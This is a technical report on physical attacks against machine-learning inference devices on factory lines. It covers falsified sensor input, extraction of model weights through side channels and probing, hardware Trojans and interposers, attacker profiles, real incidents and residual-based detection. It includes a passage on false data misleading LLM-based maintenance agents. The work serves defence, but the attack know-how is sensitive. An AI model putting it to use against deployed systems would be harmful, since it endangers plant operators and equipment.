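# Physical attacks on machine-learning devices in factories: false sensor data, stolen model weights and hardware implants

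## How a machine-learning device works on a production line

Manufacturers run machine-learning models on edge inference devices, small computers mounted on a motor or in a control cabinet. Each device runs a trained model on readings from nearby sensors and sends out the result, so the raw data need not travel to a data centre. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, determine how it computes that result. Running the model locally saves network capacity, shortens response time and allows monitoring to continue when the connection fails. It also leaves the sensors, wiring and weights within reach of people on the factory floor.

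Someone with physical access to the device could try to feed it false sensor data, copy its weights, or put extra hardware between the sensor and the processor. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, treats the problem as belonging to both AI security and embedded security. Research on AI security has mostly studied training data and misleading inputs, while embedded security deals with firmware, keys and communication links, so a device on a production line needs both.

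### A motor, a bearing and a vibration sensor

An electric motor can have an accelerometer, a sensor that measures acceleration, on its housing close to the bearing that carries the shaft. Inside the bearing, balls roll between an inner and an outer ring. If a pit forms in the outer ring, every passing ball hits it, sending a regular series of small shocks into the housing. The rhythm of the shocks depends on the shaft's speed and on which part is damaged, and a model can learn to tell the patterns apart. Bearings are worth monitoring because they have historically accounted for roughly 40 to 50 per cent of failures in rotating equipment, according to *BearingNAS* (Garavagno, Ragusa and colleagues, 2026).

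Identifying bearing faults takes little computing. Garavagno and colleagues used public recordings from a two-horsepower test motor whose bearings had artificial faults of known size. Each input was 512 consecutive readings taken at 12,000 per second, which covers 43 milliseconds, or about one and a quarter turns of the shaft. The model labelled each input as healthy or as one of nine faults. Their best model took up less than 10 kilobytes of storage, needed 625 milliseconds per run inside the sensor's own package and labelled 99.5 per cent of the test segments correctly, or all but two in 400. A four-kilobyte model labelled 85 per cent correctly. All the recordings came from one motor running at one speed without load, so these results are a better guide to how much computing the task needs than to accuracy in a plant.

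In *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026) set up a similar chain on a working rotary valve in a dairy pilot plant. A sensor node on the rotor housing took about 3,400 readings per second, grouped them into frames of 1,024 and computed the strength of the vibration at each frequency in each frame. A Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer, ran the models on site. Two of the models matched the reference labels in 99.6 and 100 per cent of test cases. But there is no accepted criterion for when a valve of this kind is worn, so the team had derived the labels from a threshold on overall vibration strength. The high scores therefore mean that the models reproduced the threshold. If somebody falsifies the readings, a plant in that position has no independent measure of wear to check the monitor's output against.

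Both systems sort present vibration into categories. To also forecast when the bearing will fail, engineers train a model to estimate its remaining useful life from a series of readings. The measurements follow much the same path as in the first two systems.

### From the bearing to the processor

*SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a modern sensor into four parts. The transducer turns the physical stimulus, here the shaking of the housing, into a weak electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens that signal and a filter suppresses noise. The analog-to-digital converter then measures the voltage at fixed intervals and outputs each measurement as a number.

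The filter removes vibration at frequencies too high for the converter to represent. A converter can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so at 12,000 samples per second the limit is 6,000 hertz. Without the filter, vibration above that limit would appear in the data as a false lower frequency, an error known as aliasing. Until it reaches the converter, the measurement is just a voltage. It carries no mark of where it came from, and any voltage of the same shape produces the same numbers.

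How much of this chain is exposed depends on the layout. Ren (2021), in *Condition Monitoring System Design Choices and Their Impact on Signal Chain Implementation*, an engineering article from the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes three layouts. In a centralised system, long analog cables run from many sensors to one box that contains the converters. An edge node holds the sensor, converter and processor in one self-contained unit. A distributed system puts the converter at the sensor and sends digital readings by cable to a central computer. Ren notes that the input terminals of the centralised box are often open to outside access, and recommends protecting them against wrong wiring and static discharge. These protections are meant to prevent accidental damage, but an attacker who wanted to connect a different signal would use the same terminals. In an edge node, the analog signal never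 leaves the unit, so the attacker would have to open it.

Some accelerometers contain their own converter and connect directly to a processor over a sensor bus, which is a short digital connection. I2C is a common type. On I2C, the processor starts every exchange. It sends the sensor's address and requests the contents of particular registers, which are small numbered storage cells, and the sensor sends them back. Many sensors also store recent samples in a queue, so the processor may read a sample some time after it was measured.

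*SentryBus* (More, Batista and colleagues, 2026) follows the measurement from the sensor's registers over the bus into the processor's memory and on into the messages that the device sends out. It starts from the premise that firmware, the device's built-in software, generally trusts a value because it arrived over the expected interface. If someone alters the value on the bus, intact firmware processes it as designed and sends a message in the correct format. Checks on the network or in the application come too late to catch the change itself.

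The in-sensor model of Garavagno and colleagues shortens this path to save power and time. The model runs inside the sensor's package, so the 12,000 readings per second stay there and only the finished label crosses the bus. This makes the waveform harder for an attacker to reach, but it exposes the label on the bus.

### Where the weights lie

Somebody trains the model elsewhere and loads the finished weights onto the device. From then on they occupy up to three kinds of memory.

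A microcontroller is a single chip with a processor and memory. Its flash storage, which keeps its contents without power, holds the model's weights and the compiled program, while its working memory holds intermediate results, according to *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025). Size is one reason for the split. In *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) measured a 277-kilobyte model that detects anomalies in machine sounds. Their four test boards each had a megabyte of flash but only 128 to 384 kilobytes of working memory.

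An accelerator is a circuit built for the multiplications and additions of a neural network. *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs* (Millar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes chips whose accelerators consist of many small processing elements, each with its own weight memory. Each time it loads a model, the device copies the weights from flash into that memory before computing, so during operation the weights exist in both places. One such chip, the MAX78000, has 512 kilobytes of flash and 442 kilobytes of accelerator memory for weights. On it, a model for machine faults took 184 kilobytes of flash, including the program, and 134 kilobytes of accelerator memory. Across the paper's test models, the chip spent on average six to ten times as long moving data as computing with it.

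Larger devices such as the Jetson Nano load the model from storage into working memory, which may be in separate chips on the circuit board. In *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (2019), Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues point out that an attacker who can probe the connection to those chips could record the model as it loads. Encrypting the stored file protects the weights only in storage, because the processor must decrypt them to run the model. Oesch and colleagues warn that even with encrypted storage and a checked start-up, a network can still expose its parameters while it runs.

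A chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary with the data it processes, including the model's weights, even when nobody can read those weights from memory. Such a by-product is called a side channel, and a recording of it during one run of the model is called a trace.

### What the output sets in motion

The device sends its result either to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads signals and switches machinery, or to the maintenance team as a warning or work order. If an attacker causes a wrong result, the PLC can slow or stop the motor at once, whereas a technician may first walk over and listen to the bearing.

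In some products the model already runs on the same chip as the controls. Texas Instruments (2025) describes a microcontroller for real-time motor control with a built-in neural accelerator, intended for uses including predictive maintenance and motor fault detection. In *TMS320F28P550SJ*, a support thread about that chip, an engineer told Xia that the accelerator runs the model independently of the main processor and sets a flag when it finishes.

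Software is also taking over maintenance steps that people used to perform. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) study agents based on large language models that read sensor data, look up the procedure and issue the work order. False data can suppress a repair that a failing machine needs or trigger the replacement of a healthy part. Arunkumar and colleagues add that an attacker may have the lesser goal of raising so many doubtful cases that the system hands everything to a human planner and stops being useful.

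The damage a false reading can cause depends on what the monitor replaced. The dairy plant used to change its valve every year regardless of condition. A fixed schedule like this is wasteful, but false readings can't delay it. If a factory drops the schedule and relies on the model's output, only the sensor path can prompt a repair.

### Three scenarios and four aims

False data injection means replacing true measurements with values the attacker chooses. On the motor, an attacker can do this at any point before the model, from the accelerometer's mounting through the analog cable to the digital readings. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still computes correctly, but on false input.

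Weight extraction targets the device's flash storage, working memory and accelerator. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines extraction to include both recovering the exact parameters and building a close approximation. An attacker can extract a model from a cloud service by sending queries and training a substitute on the answers. Physical access to an edge device also lets the attacker use side channels and hardware interfaces. The motor's readings and alarms can stay normal throughout, so a factory that monitors only its process data may not notice the extraction.

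A hardware implant acts between the transducer and the processor. It may be an interposer, a device inserted into a link so that the attacker can change any of the traffic, all of which passes through the device. It may also be a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a circuit that stays inactive until triggered. Wang and colleagues consider Trojans built into a sensor before delivery or added during later maintenance. Implants mostly serve to inject false data, so their effect overlaps with that of other false-sensor-data attacks. However, they can alter readings selectively and long after the person who installed them has left. A Trojan can also leave every reading correct during an acceptance test.

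The same act can serve different aims, such as sabotage or theft of trade secrets. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency, defines sabotage as deliberate action to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure. On the motor, that could mean hiding a fault until the bearing seizes. Theft of trade secrets targets the weights, because developing a good model costs money and a competitor could buy or use the copy. A stolen model can also help someone prepare a later attack. Isakov and colleagues note that an attacker who has the model can far more easily find inputs that mislead it, and Oesch and colleagues add that such inputs often work against similar models elsewhere. Weights from one factory's motor monitor may therefore help somebody falsify readings in another.

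The least dramatic aim is to hide poor work. CISA lists failure to follow maintenance procedures as a form of sabotage, but a contractor who skipped lubricating a motor and wants a clean record is not trying to break it. A saboteur may need one wrong decision at the right moment, while someone hiding bad work needs readings that look plausible for months.

### What an attacker can reach

Oesch and colleagues sort attackers by access. The right-hand column applies their four profiles to the motor monitor.

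| Profile | Access according to Oesch and colleagues | On the motor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A1, input and query access | Chooses inputs, such as sensor stimuli, and observes the normal outputs | Disturbs the accelerometer and watches for an alarm |
| A2, software control | Controls an application, the operating system or a driver outside the trusted boundary | Runs a program of their own through a service login |
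| A3, device capture | Holds the device, reads its storage, uses debug interfaces, measures power draw or emissions, attempts limited fault injection | Opens the cabinet or removes the unit |
| A4, laboratory access | Can also remove a chip's packaging and probe its interior | Takes the unit to a specialised laboratory |

Fault injection means disturbing a chip, for instance through its power supply, to cause an error the attacker can exploit. The trusted boundary usually encloses a trusted execution environment, a processor area that is isolated from the operating system and that holds keys and runs sensitive code.

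The order roughly follows the access each profile requires, but Oesch and colleagues call it "not a strict hierarchy". Software alone can trigger some faults. In two attacks they cite, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, researchers broke commercial trusted execution environments by misusing the processor's own power-management controls, without attaching any instrument to the chip. Conversely, a person holding the device does not automatically control what runs inside its protected area. A factory that has locked its cabinets against A3 may therefore still be open to A2, or vice versa. An interposer spans two profiles, because installing one takes A3's access but gives the attacker a choice of inputs, which is A1.

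In 2019, Isakov and colleagues distinguished measuring emissions, which requires being close to the circuit board but not touching it, from probing the board itself. Oesch and colleagues put both under device capture. The older distinction is worth keeping for factories, because an attacker can measure emissions while standing next to a closed cabinet but must open it to probe the board.

A security claim depends on the attacker's resources as well as the attacker's access. These resources include the number of queries or traces, the time, the equipment and the number of captured devices. A vendor's statement that a product "resists extraction" means little without these figures. Side-channel attacks typically average many recordings of the same computation, so a device that withstands a short attack may leak its weights in a longer one. Invasive attacks often destroy the chip, and Isakov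 and colleagues expect that an attacker may use up several devices before succeeding. A large fleet of identical devices is more exposed because it gives the attacker spare targets, and extracting the model from one device reveals the model on all of them. The four profiles don't cover a sensor that arrives with a Trojan already inside, because Oesch and colleagues treat supply-chain compromise separately.

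The profiles describe capabilities, so which one a worker fits depends on what the job lets them touch. A machine operator normally fits A1. The operator can reach the accelerometer on every shift and see which alarms follow. They have months to do this, but little equipment and perhaps no key to the cabinet. A maintenance contractor often combines A2 and A3, since the work may require a service login, an open cabinet and a laptop that nobody would question. If the contractor takes units away for repair, or keeps the ones the factory replaces, time is no longer a constraint and A4 becomes possible.

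A night-time intruder has A3 for a few hours, usually without credentials or knowledge of the installation. That may be long enough to copy an unprotected storage chip or tamper with a cable, but hardly long enough for a long series of measurements. Stealing the unit removes the time limit, but somebody will notice in the morning that it is missing. CISA also describes collusion between insiders and an outside party. For example, an operator who can swap a monitor for an identical spare could provide the access, and a partner with a laboratory could provide the equipment.

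## Why factory floors are exposed, and what incidents are on record

A factory can't keep an edge inference device bolted to a motor in a locked room and log everyone who enters, as a data centre can with its computers, because the people who run, clean, adjust and repair the motor have to stand next to it. If the line runs day and night, several crews share the same machines. A technician who finds an unfamiliar box or a re-routed cable can't easily tell whether another shift, a contractor or somebody else was responsible, and may reasonably assume there was a legitimate reason for it.

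A lock on the control cabinet protects the device only while the cabinet is shut. Technicians open cabinets to find faults, and when a fault keeps coming back, it is tempting to leave the door open or the key in the lock. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens or measured how much shift work adds to the problem. Workers in many factories also bypass the safety devices on their machines, a closely related habit that the German accident insurers, who pay for the resulting injuries, have surveyed twice.

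### Workers already falsify sensor readings

Machine tools often have a guard door with a position switch. The controller lets the tool run as long as the switch signals that the door is closed. A worker who wants to watch the cut or clear a jam can make the switch send that signal while the door is open. This is in effect false data injection, although the false reading is a single yes or no and the worker only wants to get on with the job.

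The more recent estimate comes from *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey that DGUV, the German insurers' umbrella body, ran between 2020 and 2022. Most of the 839 respondents were workplace safety specialists. On average, they estimated that workers bypass safety devices on 27.2 per cent of the machines in their companies, 17.2 per cent temporarily for a particular task and 10 per cent permanently. In wood and metal processing, the combined figure was 39.6 per cent.

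These numbers are less reliable than their decimal places suggest, because nobody inspected the machines and the individual estimates varied widely. DGUV also recruited respondents at safety fairs, through trade journals and on social media, which probably attracted people who already thought the subject was important.

The 27.2 per cent isn't directly comparable with the result of the insurers' first survey. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) estimated just under 37 per cent from 940 respondents, but that figure is a share of safety devices, not of machines, and covers only metalworking. The nearest figure in the later survey is the 39.6 per cent for wood and metal. More than half of the later respondents believe that bypassing has become less common over the past decade, but the two surveys can't confirm this.

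Apfeld and colleagues also collected details of 202 cases of bypassed devices. Inspectors filled in a form when they came across a bypassed device or when somebody at the plant pointed one out, so the sample probably contains too many obvious cases. Bypassing a device took about 12 minutes on average. Workers needed no specially made or purchased tool for roughly three-quarters of the bypasses, and they could quickly undo over 90 per cent of all the bypasses, for instance before an inspection. When workers bypassed a device for one task, they left it bypassed during automatic running in more than two-thirds of cases.

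Outside firms also bypass safety devices. In the later survey, 21.3 per cent of respondents had known a machine manufacturer's staff to do so during commissioning or servicing, and fewer than a third could rule it out. Some reported that fitters had explained how to do it. In 19 of the 202 earlier cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the plant how to bypass the device, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or a key. Plants call in these technicians because they know the machine better than the plant's staff do, so the plant's staff are poorly placed to judge whether a change to a sensor was part of the job.

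Most of the pressure comes from lost production time. Of the reasons respondents gave Apfeld and colleagues in their own words, 43 per cent concerned faster work, deadlines or output. Respondents to the later survey most often said workers bypass devices for troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3 per cent), followed by set-up and repair. Half of them knew of a case in their company where a superior knew about the bypass. Where superiors tolerated the practice, an estimated 33 per cent of machines were affected, against 22.9 per cent elsewhere. The same pressure discourages inspection. Checking the wiring of a sensor on a running motor may mean stopping the motor, and a manager who accepts an open guard door to keep production going is unlikely to stop the line to look for an implant that has caused no visible trouble.

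The 202 cases also give an idea of how long factories keep equipment. Of the machines involved, 58 per cent dated from 1995 or later, so up to 42 per cent were at least nine years old when the insurers analysed the cases in 2004. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) notes that bypassing affects newer machines as well as older ones, so age doesn't explain it. But an edge inference device fitted to an old machine has to work with whatever signals the machine already provides, and few designers of that period had any reason to protect a sensor signal against forgery.

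All this makes a malicious change somewhat harder to notice. In a plant where a quarter of the machines have altered safety devices, workers are unlikely to report someone working on a sensor with a screwdriver, and that person can give an innocent explanation if asked.

Someone who tampers with a vibration sensor has less cover than someone who tampers with a door switch, however, because workers mainly bypass devices that hinder them. In the later survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypass movable guards. The figure was 14.9 per cent for light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less. An accelerometer on a motor housing gets in nobody's way, so a person caught rewiring it can't plausibly say that it was hindering their work. But if the model keeps stopping the motor on false alarms, honest workers also have a motive to tamper with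 the monitor, and a dishonest worker who does so no longer stands out.

### Signals that carry no proof of origin

An attacker who reaches a factory's sensor wiring usually faces no check on who is sending data. In *Hardware Security in Advanced Manufacturing*, Monjur, Calzadillas and colleagues (2022) argue that research on factory security has concentrated on the network and neglected the sensors and small computers attached to it. They list default passwords, outdated firmware, obsolete operating systems, poorly protected storage and insecure communication protocols as openings for attackers. They add that a factory can choose certified suppliers but has no control over its suppliers' suppliers.

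In a longer study, *Hardware Security Risks and Threat Analyses in Advanced Manufacturing Industry* (2023), Monjur and colleagues set out three attack models. The first covers the sensing node, which on the motor monitor would be the accelerometer and its circuitry. The second covers local storage and processing, which corresponds to the edge inference device and its weights. The third covers the wired and wireless links between them. The study includes practical attacks with hardware Trojans, fault injection and interfering external signals.

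The 2022 paper describes several experiments of this kind. The team built a sensor node from a cheap hobbyist board to measure temperature and humidity and send the readings over LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio system. They then added a hardware Trojan with its own trigger circuit, which could alter a reading, resend an old one or fill the radio channel with meaningless messages. Recordings of the radio spectrum showed the repeated and the meaningless messages being sent. The team also intercepted sensor messages by radio, but an eavesdropper would have needed the encryption key, which was stored on a cloud server, to read them.

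In a different test, Monjur and colleagues placed a Trojan in a simplified analog sensing circuit, where it could add a small voltage to the measurement. While the Trojan was dormant, the circuit's bandwidth stayed the same and its power consumption rose by only about two per cent, so they conclude that ordinary functional tests and power measurements would miss it. Once active, the Trojan cut the bandwidth by more than 90 per cent, but this shows up only if somebody tests the circuit while the Trojan is running.

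The most useful result for a factory came from tests in a manufacturing centre, where the team compared the Trojan's effect with ordinary radio interference. In four trials, the Trojan caused the loss of 1.9 to 3.6 per cent of messages, while interference caused the loss of 2.1 to 3.6 per cent. In a further run with the transmitter and receiver 38 metres apart, the Trojan caused the loss of four of 68 messages and background noise caused the loss of eight. Somebody monitoring only the rate of lost messages could not have distinguished the attack from ordinary interference.

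The team's Trojan was mild, though, and one that blocked half the messages would have been noticed at once. Missing readings are also a lesser problem than false ones, which can make a worn bearing look healthy. The node ran no machine-learning model, and the researchers had modified it themselves, so the experiments don't show how an attacker would get such a node into a working plant. Since then, *Unified Attack Modeling and Mitigation Framework for Multiple Physical Attacks* (Monjur, 2026) has compared a hardware-level detector for jamming and replayed messages with detectors based on neural networks.

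### Maroochy Shire, 2000

The classic insider attack on an industrial control system targeted a sewage network in Maroochy Shire, a district in Queensland, Australia. The network was not a factory and had no inference devices.

The network had 142 pumping stations. A small computer at each one reported alarms to a central computer and received commands to start and stop the pumps, all by analog two-way radio. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for about two years as an employee of the contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down in January 2000. According to Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, he then drove around the district on at least 46 occasions with stolen radio equipment and a laptop. He used one of the contractor's station computers to send messages under the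 identities of real pumping stations. Pumps didn't run when they should have, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

It took weeks to recognise this as an attack. The timeline in Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) begins in late January, when the newly installed system developed strange faults. The council suspected the installation and had the contractor reinstall and check everything. The faults continued, and because the system kept no logs, the engineers could see little of what was happening. They installed a logging program in early February and confirmed on 16 March that a person was causing the faults. The sewage overflow happened ten days later, when field crews were already operating pumps by hand.

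An investigator named Yager traced the false messages to pumping station 14, but when he went there he found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then gave the real station a new number, so that any further message from "station 14" had to be false. The intruder switched to number 1 and later to number 4. Police, who by then had Boden under surveillance, stopped his car on the night of 23 April and found a station computer set to number 4. A court sentenced him to two years in prison. The council had spent 176,000 Australian dollars and Hunter Watertech more than 500,000, and the number of faults didn't return to normal until October.

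At his trial Boden argued that malfunctions or mistakes by council employees could have produced some of the messages. He pointed to identical messages from other addresses on the same day. Experts replied that these had come from maintenance staff trying to repair the damage. The court accepted that Boden had sent the other messages. The dispute shows that once people start to fix a tampered system, their changes get mixed up with the attacker's in any records.

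Maroochy is strong evidence for two of the causes of exposure. The system accepted a station's number as proof of its identity, and a contractor's employee left his job with the knowledge, and somehow the equipment, to exploit that. Idaho National Laboratory points out that support staff could have noticed the missing equipment before any sewage spilled. The case is weaker evidence about physical access to devices, because Boden worked by radio from a car and did not need to open a cabinet.

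### A hidden computer in a bank, 2025

A more recent case does involve planted hardware. In 2025 the security company Group-IB described how a criminal group it calls UNC2891 had gained physical access to a bank and connected a Raspberry Pi, a pocket-sized computer, to the same network switch as a cash machine. The computer had a 4G modem, so the attackers could reach the bank's internal network without passing through its firewall. They wanted to manipulate the server that authorises cash withdrawals, but the investigators stopped them before they succeeded. Here too the victim was not a factory, and the attackers were not interested in sensors or models.

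The intrusion showed up in network traffic. One of the bank's monitoring servers was sending a signal every ten minutes and repeatedly trying to contact the hidden Raspberry Pi. Standard forensic tools did not show the program responsible, because the attackers had disguised it and hidden it from those tools. Investigators found it only after copying the server's entire working memory. Even after the bank removed the Raspberry Pi, the attackers still had access through a mail server they had already compromised.

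Criminals have therefore planted a small computer inside a guarded building. Investigators found the device because it had to communicate to be useful, and its communication left traces. A factory should be careful about taking comfort from this, because an interposer between a sensor and a processor can work without any network connection, so a search of network traffic would not reveal it.

The group had been active for years by then. Infosecurity Magazine's *UNC2891 Money Mule Network Reveals Full Scope of ATM Fraud Operation* dates three intrusions at two Indonesian banks to February 2022, November 2023 and July 2024. Group-IB goes further on the web page promoting its full report, *UNC2891*, where it describes undetected access since 2017 across dozens of banking systems. The three dated intrusions support a long campaign with late discovery, but they don't show that the attackers went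 undetected in any one bank for seven years.

### Cases that came to light in 2026

The industrial insider cases in the news in autumn 2026 differ from the attacks covered in this report. In October, a former infrastructure engineer at Messer North America, an industrial gas company, was sentenced to 32 months in prison. Townsend (2026) reports in *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* that he had deleted administrator accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare the company's servers. He attacked the company's computer network, not its production devices. The attack took place in 2023, according to Topping (2026) in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*.

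In November US prosecutors charged an employee of an ethanol plant in Peoria, Illinois, over an emailed threat that said there were explosives at the plant. *FBI Arrests One in Illinois Ethanol Plant Bomb* (Backus, 2026) reports that authorities found a device there and evacuated some 2,500 homes. The employee, who had been a trainee for ten months, has pleaded not guilty. If the charges are proven, the case shows that an insider who wants to cause alarm can use cruder means than falsifying a vibration signal.

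The closest recent case of physical interference with sensing happened on a railway. In September 2026, saboteurs in the Netherlands fixed pipes to tracks, which disturbed the systems that alert drivers to other trains on the line. Darroch (2026), in *Third suspect arrested over nationwide railway sabotage campaign*, reports that rail services stopped across the country. The saboteurs needed no login or understanding of software. But rail tracks, unlike factory floors, run through open country, and the effect was obvious within hours. Someone who wants a failing bearing to look healthy needs the sensor to seem to be working normally.

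There seems to be no public report from these two years of a malicious implant found in a factory's sensor wiring. Companies do find hardware that nobody planned for. The security vendor Claroty analysed 45 million devices at 30,000 sites and found tens of thousands of consumer devices, including game consoles, entertainment devices and connected cars, on industrial, hospital and commercial networks (*New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices*, 2026). *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026) treats the finding as evidence of gaps in the barriers between networks. These devices are well below one per cent of the total, and a games console is hardly an attack, but somebody connected each one and the site's controls did not prevent it. Claroty could count them because they appear on a network, which a silent interposer would not.

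### Rare or unreported?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case of anyone falsifying the input of a factory's edge inference device, extracting its weights through physical access, or placing an implant in front of it. A plant manager with a limited budget could reasonably decide to spend it on other things.

The figures on known breaches support that view. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), from the US telecommunications company's annual study, draws on more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries. System intrusion, social engineering and basic attacks on web applications made up 91 per cent of breaches in manufacturing, according to *Verizon Unveils Latest Data Breach Report* (2026). Malware was present in 75 per cent of the sector's breaches, and ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, in 61 per cent, according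 to *Verizon Report Fuels Feedback on AI, Patching, Vulnerability Management*. All other patterns made up the remaining 9 per cent, but insiders may have been involved in more breaches than that, since an employee can also help with an intrusion that falls under one of the three main patterns.

Remote attacks also take less effort per victim than physical ones. A physical attacker has to travel, can hit only one site at a time and risks being recognised. Nozomi Networks' *French Supermarket Fridge Cyberattacks and the Risks of Internet-Connected OT* describes how attackers took over refrigeration controllers in hundreds of French supermarkets because the controllers were exposed to the internet. AI is reducing the effort further. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that in tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen, AI models broke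 into industrial control networks and manipulated physical equipment in just over 16 minutes.

Guards and cameras raise that risk for a stranger, but much less for a contractor with an appointment. A camera can record a technician opening the cabinet, but installing an implant looks much the same on video as a legitimate repair. Cameras can also introduce security weaknesses. Monjur and colleagues note that in 2021 hackers broke into the servers of a company that supplied cameras to Tesla's factory and retrieved archived customer data.

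A physical attack costs less for people who already have access to the factory. A maintenance worker can reach the motor at no extra cost, and the bypasses in the German cases took 12 minutes on average. A remote attack may not be possible if the device has no network connection, or if the aim is to hide poor work on one particular motor. Cost therefore makes it unlikely that organised criminals will physically attack many factories, but it is a weaker reason to doubt an attack by a single employee with a grudge or a contractor with something to hide.

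The number of reported attacks may not reflect how often they happen. An attack enters the public record only if someone notices a problem and suspects a person instead of a fault, an investigator traces it to the sensor or the device, and the company or a court discloses the result. At Maroochy it took about seven weeks to suspect a person, although the attacker was causing dozens of faults and spilling sewage. At Messer more than two years passed between the attack and the sentence, so insider attacks from 2025 and 2026 may not have reached court yet.

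The three attacks differ in how likely they are to be noticed and investigated. If somebody copies the model's weights, the owner may never learn of it unless the model turns up at a competitor. If false readings hide a worn bearing until it seizes, staff will see the failure, but bearings fail so often that nobody investigates. The technician replaces the bearing and may complain that the monitor missed the wear. An implant that falsifies readings leads to the same kind of failure, and staff have no sign of tampering until somebody opens the device's housing.

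Breach statistics also miss attacks that only falsify data, because Verizon counts a breach when data reach somebody who should not have them. Stolen weights would qualify if the owner noticed the theft, but a false vibration reading would not, however much damage it caused. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020), written by a committee of water engineers, reports that no comprehensive public compilation of incidents existed for their industry. Joe Weiss, who co-wrote the Maroochy study, insists in Control Global's *There have been many publicly documented control system cyberattacks* that numerous attacks with physical damage are on public record. His examples show that such attacks do happen to control systems in general, but the first on his list, Maroochy, was a radio attack on a control network, not on a machine-learning device.

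The absence of recorded attacks is poor evidence that none have happened if nobody keeps records of them. Before the first of the German surveys, accident reports did not list the bypassing of safety devices as a separate item, and the insurers' statistics had no code for it, so they showed no cases. When the insurers asked safety specialists, the specialists estimated that about a third of the devices in metalworking were affected. That figure can't be applied to implants in vibration monitors, because bypassing a guard saves a worker time every day, while very few people gain anything from falsifying a bearing's vibration.

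The lack of reported cases makes it unlikely that physical attacks on inference devices regularly destroy expensive machines or injure people. If they did, investigators would look more closely at the wreckage, and at least a few cases would probably have surfaced in court, as Boden's did. The public record doesn't support any estimate of how common quieter attacks with moderate damage are, or how often weights are copied, so any percentage a plant gives them in its risk assessment is made up. A plant can more reliably assess what a false reading from a particular monitor could cause and how many people could produce one. For most plants, controllers open to the internet will still be the first priority, because attacks on those are both documented and frequent.

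## Rewired sensors and false readings: experiments on industrial monitoring

Someone can mislead the model by moving a sensor or its cable. The edge inference device still passes every start-up check because its software and weights are unchanged, but the readings no longer come from the machine named in the work order. The only link between a channel and a motor is usually a label that someone typed in at installation.

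### What rewiring can mean

Suppose a plant has two identical motors, A with a worn bearing and B with a healthy one, and someone swaps their accelerometer cables. Both sensors still give accurate readings and the model still detects the worn bearing, but the warning is for motor B. A technician takes B apart, finds no fault and blames the model, while A keeps running. If the person instead moves A's accelerometer onto B's housing, both channels show a healthy motor and no warning appears.

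A cruder attack is to disconnect the sensor. The converter keeps producing numbers from the open input, typically a flat line or stray electrical noise. A model that sorts vibration into ten labels will still assign one of them, and it can't report a missing sensor unless its designers added a separate check. Replacing the signal with a constant voltage looks just as odd on a vibration channel, but it can look plausible for hours on a slowly changing quantity such as temperature. Replaying a recording of the same motor in good condition is the hardest of these attacks to recognise from the signal alone, because the recording has the noise and rhythm of a real machine.

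Simple software can catch crude changes by checking for out-of-range values, flat lines and sudden jumps. A more plausible false signal can still be caught if it disagrees with the plant's other data from the same moment. Much of a motor's vibration depends on its shaft speed, so a replayed recording stops matching when the motor changes speed. Swapping the signals of two identical motors under the same load avoids this mismatch.

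Crude changes can still work for an attacker. A contractor who wants to hide poor work, for example, may only need to loosen a sensor cable. This looks like an accident, and if nobody repairs the dead channel for a month, it hides a worn bearing for that month as well as a forged signal would.

All these changes happen before the converter, so a device that signs its readings would sign the false ones too. An interposer on the digital side could also falsify readings, and do so more selectively.

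In the experiments that follow, the researchers altered values on a network or in a data file, without moving any cables. Their results show what false readings do once they arrive and how well various checks detect them, but not how easily a person at the wiring terminals could produce them.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Operators who can't trust a sensor can check its readings against what is physically possible. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (Lesi, Juliato and colleagues at Intel, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 50 miles per hour, whose next speed reading can't be 70 whatever the throttle does. A model of the process predicts each measurement, and the difference between the reported and predicted values is called the residual. Engineers first used this method to find faulty equipment. They call it analytical redundancy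 because the model partly replaces a second sensor.

The residual is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a limit. It checks each reading separately, so an attacker can keep the residual just below the limit indefinitely.

The cumulative-sum test adds up small deviations instead:

S(t+1) = max(0, S(t) + |r(t)| − δ), with an alarm when S exceeds τ.

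Here |r(t)| is the absolute value of the residual at reading t. The running total S starts at zero. Each reading adds |r(t)| to S and subtracts a fixed allowance δ, but S can't fall below zero. Engineers set δ somewhat above the average |r(t)| in normal operation, so that S keeps falling back toward zero. If |r(t)| stays above δ for long enough, S passes the threshold τ, the alarm sounds and S resets to zero.

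### False readings in a water-treatment plant

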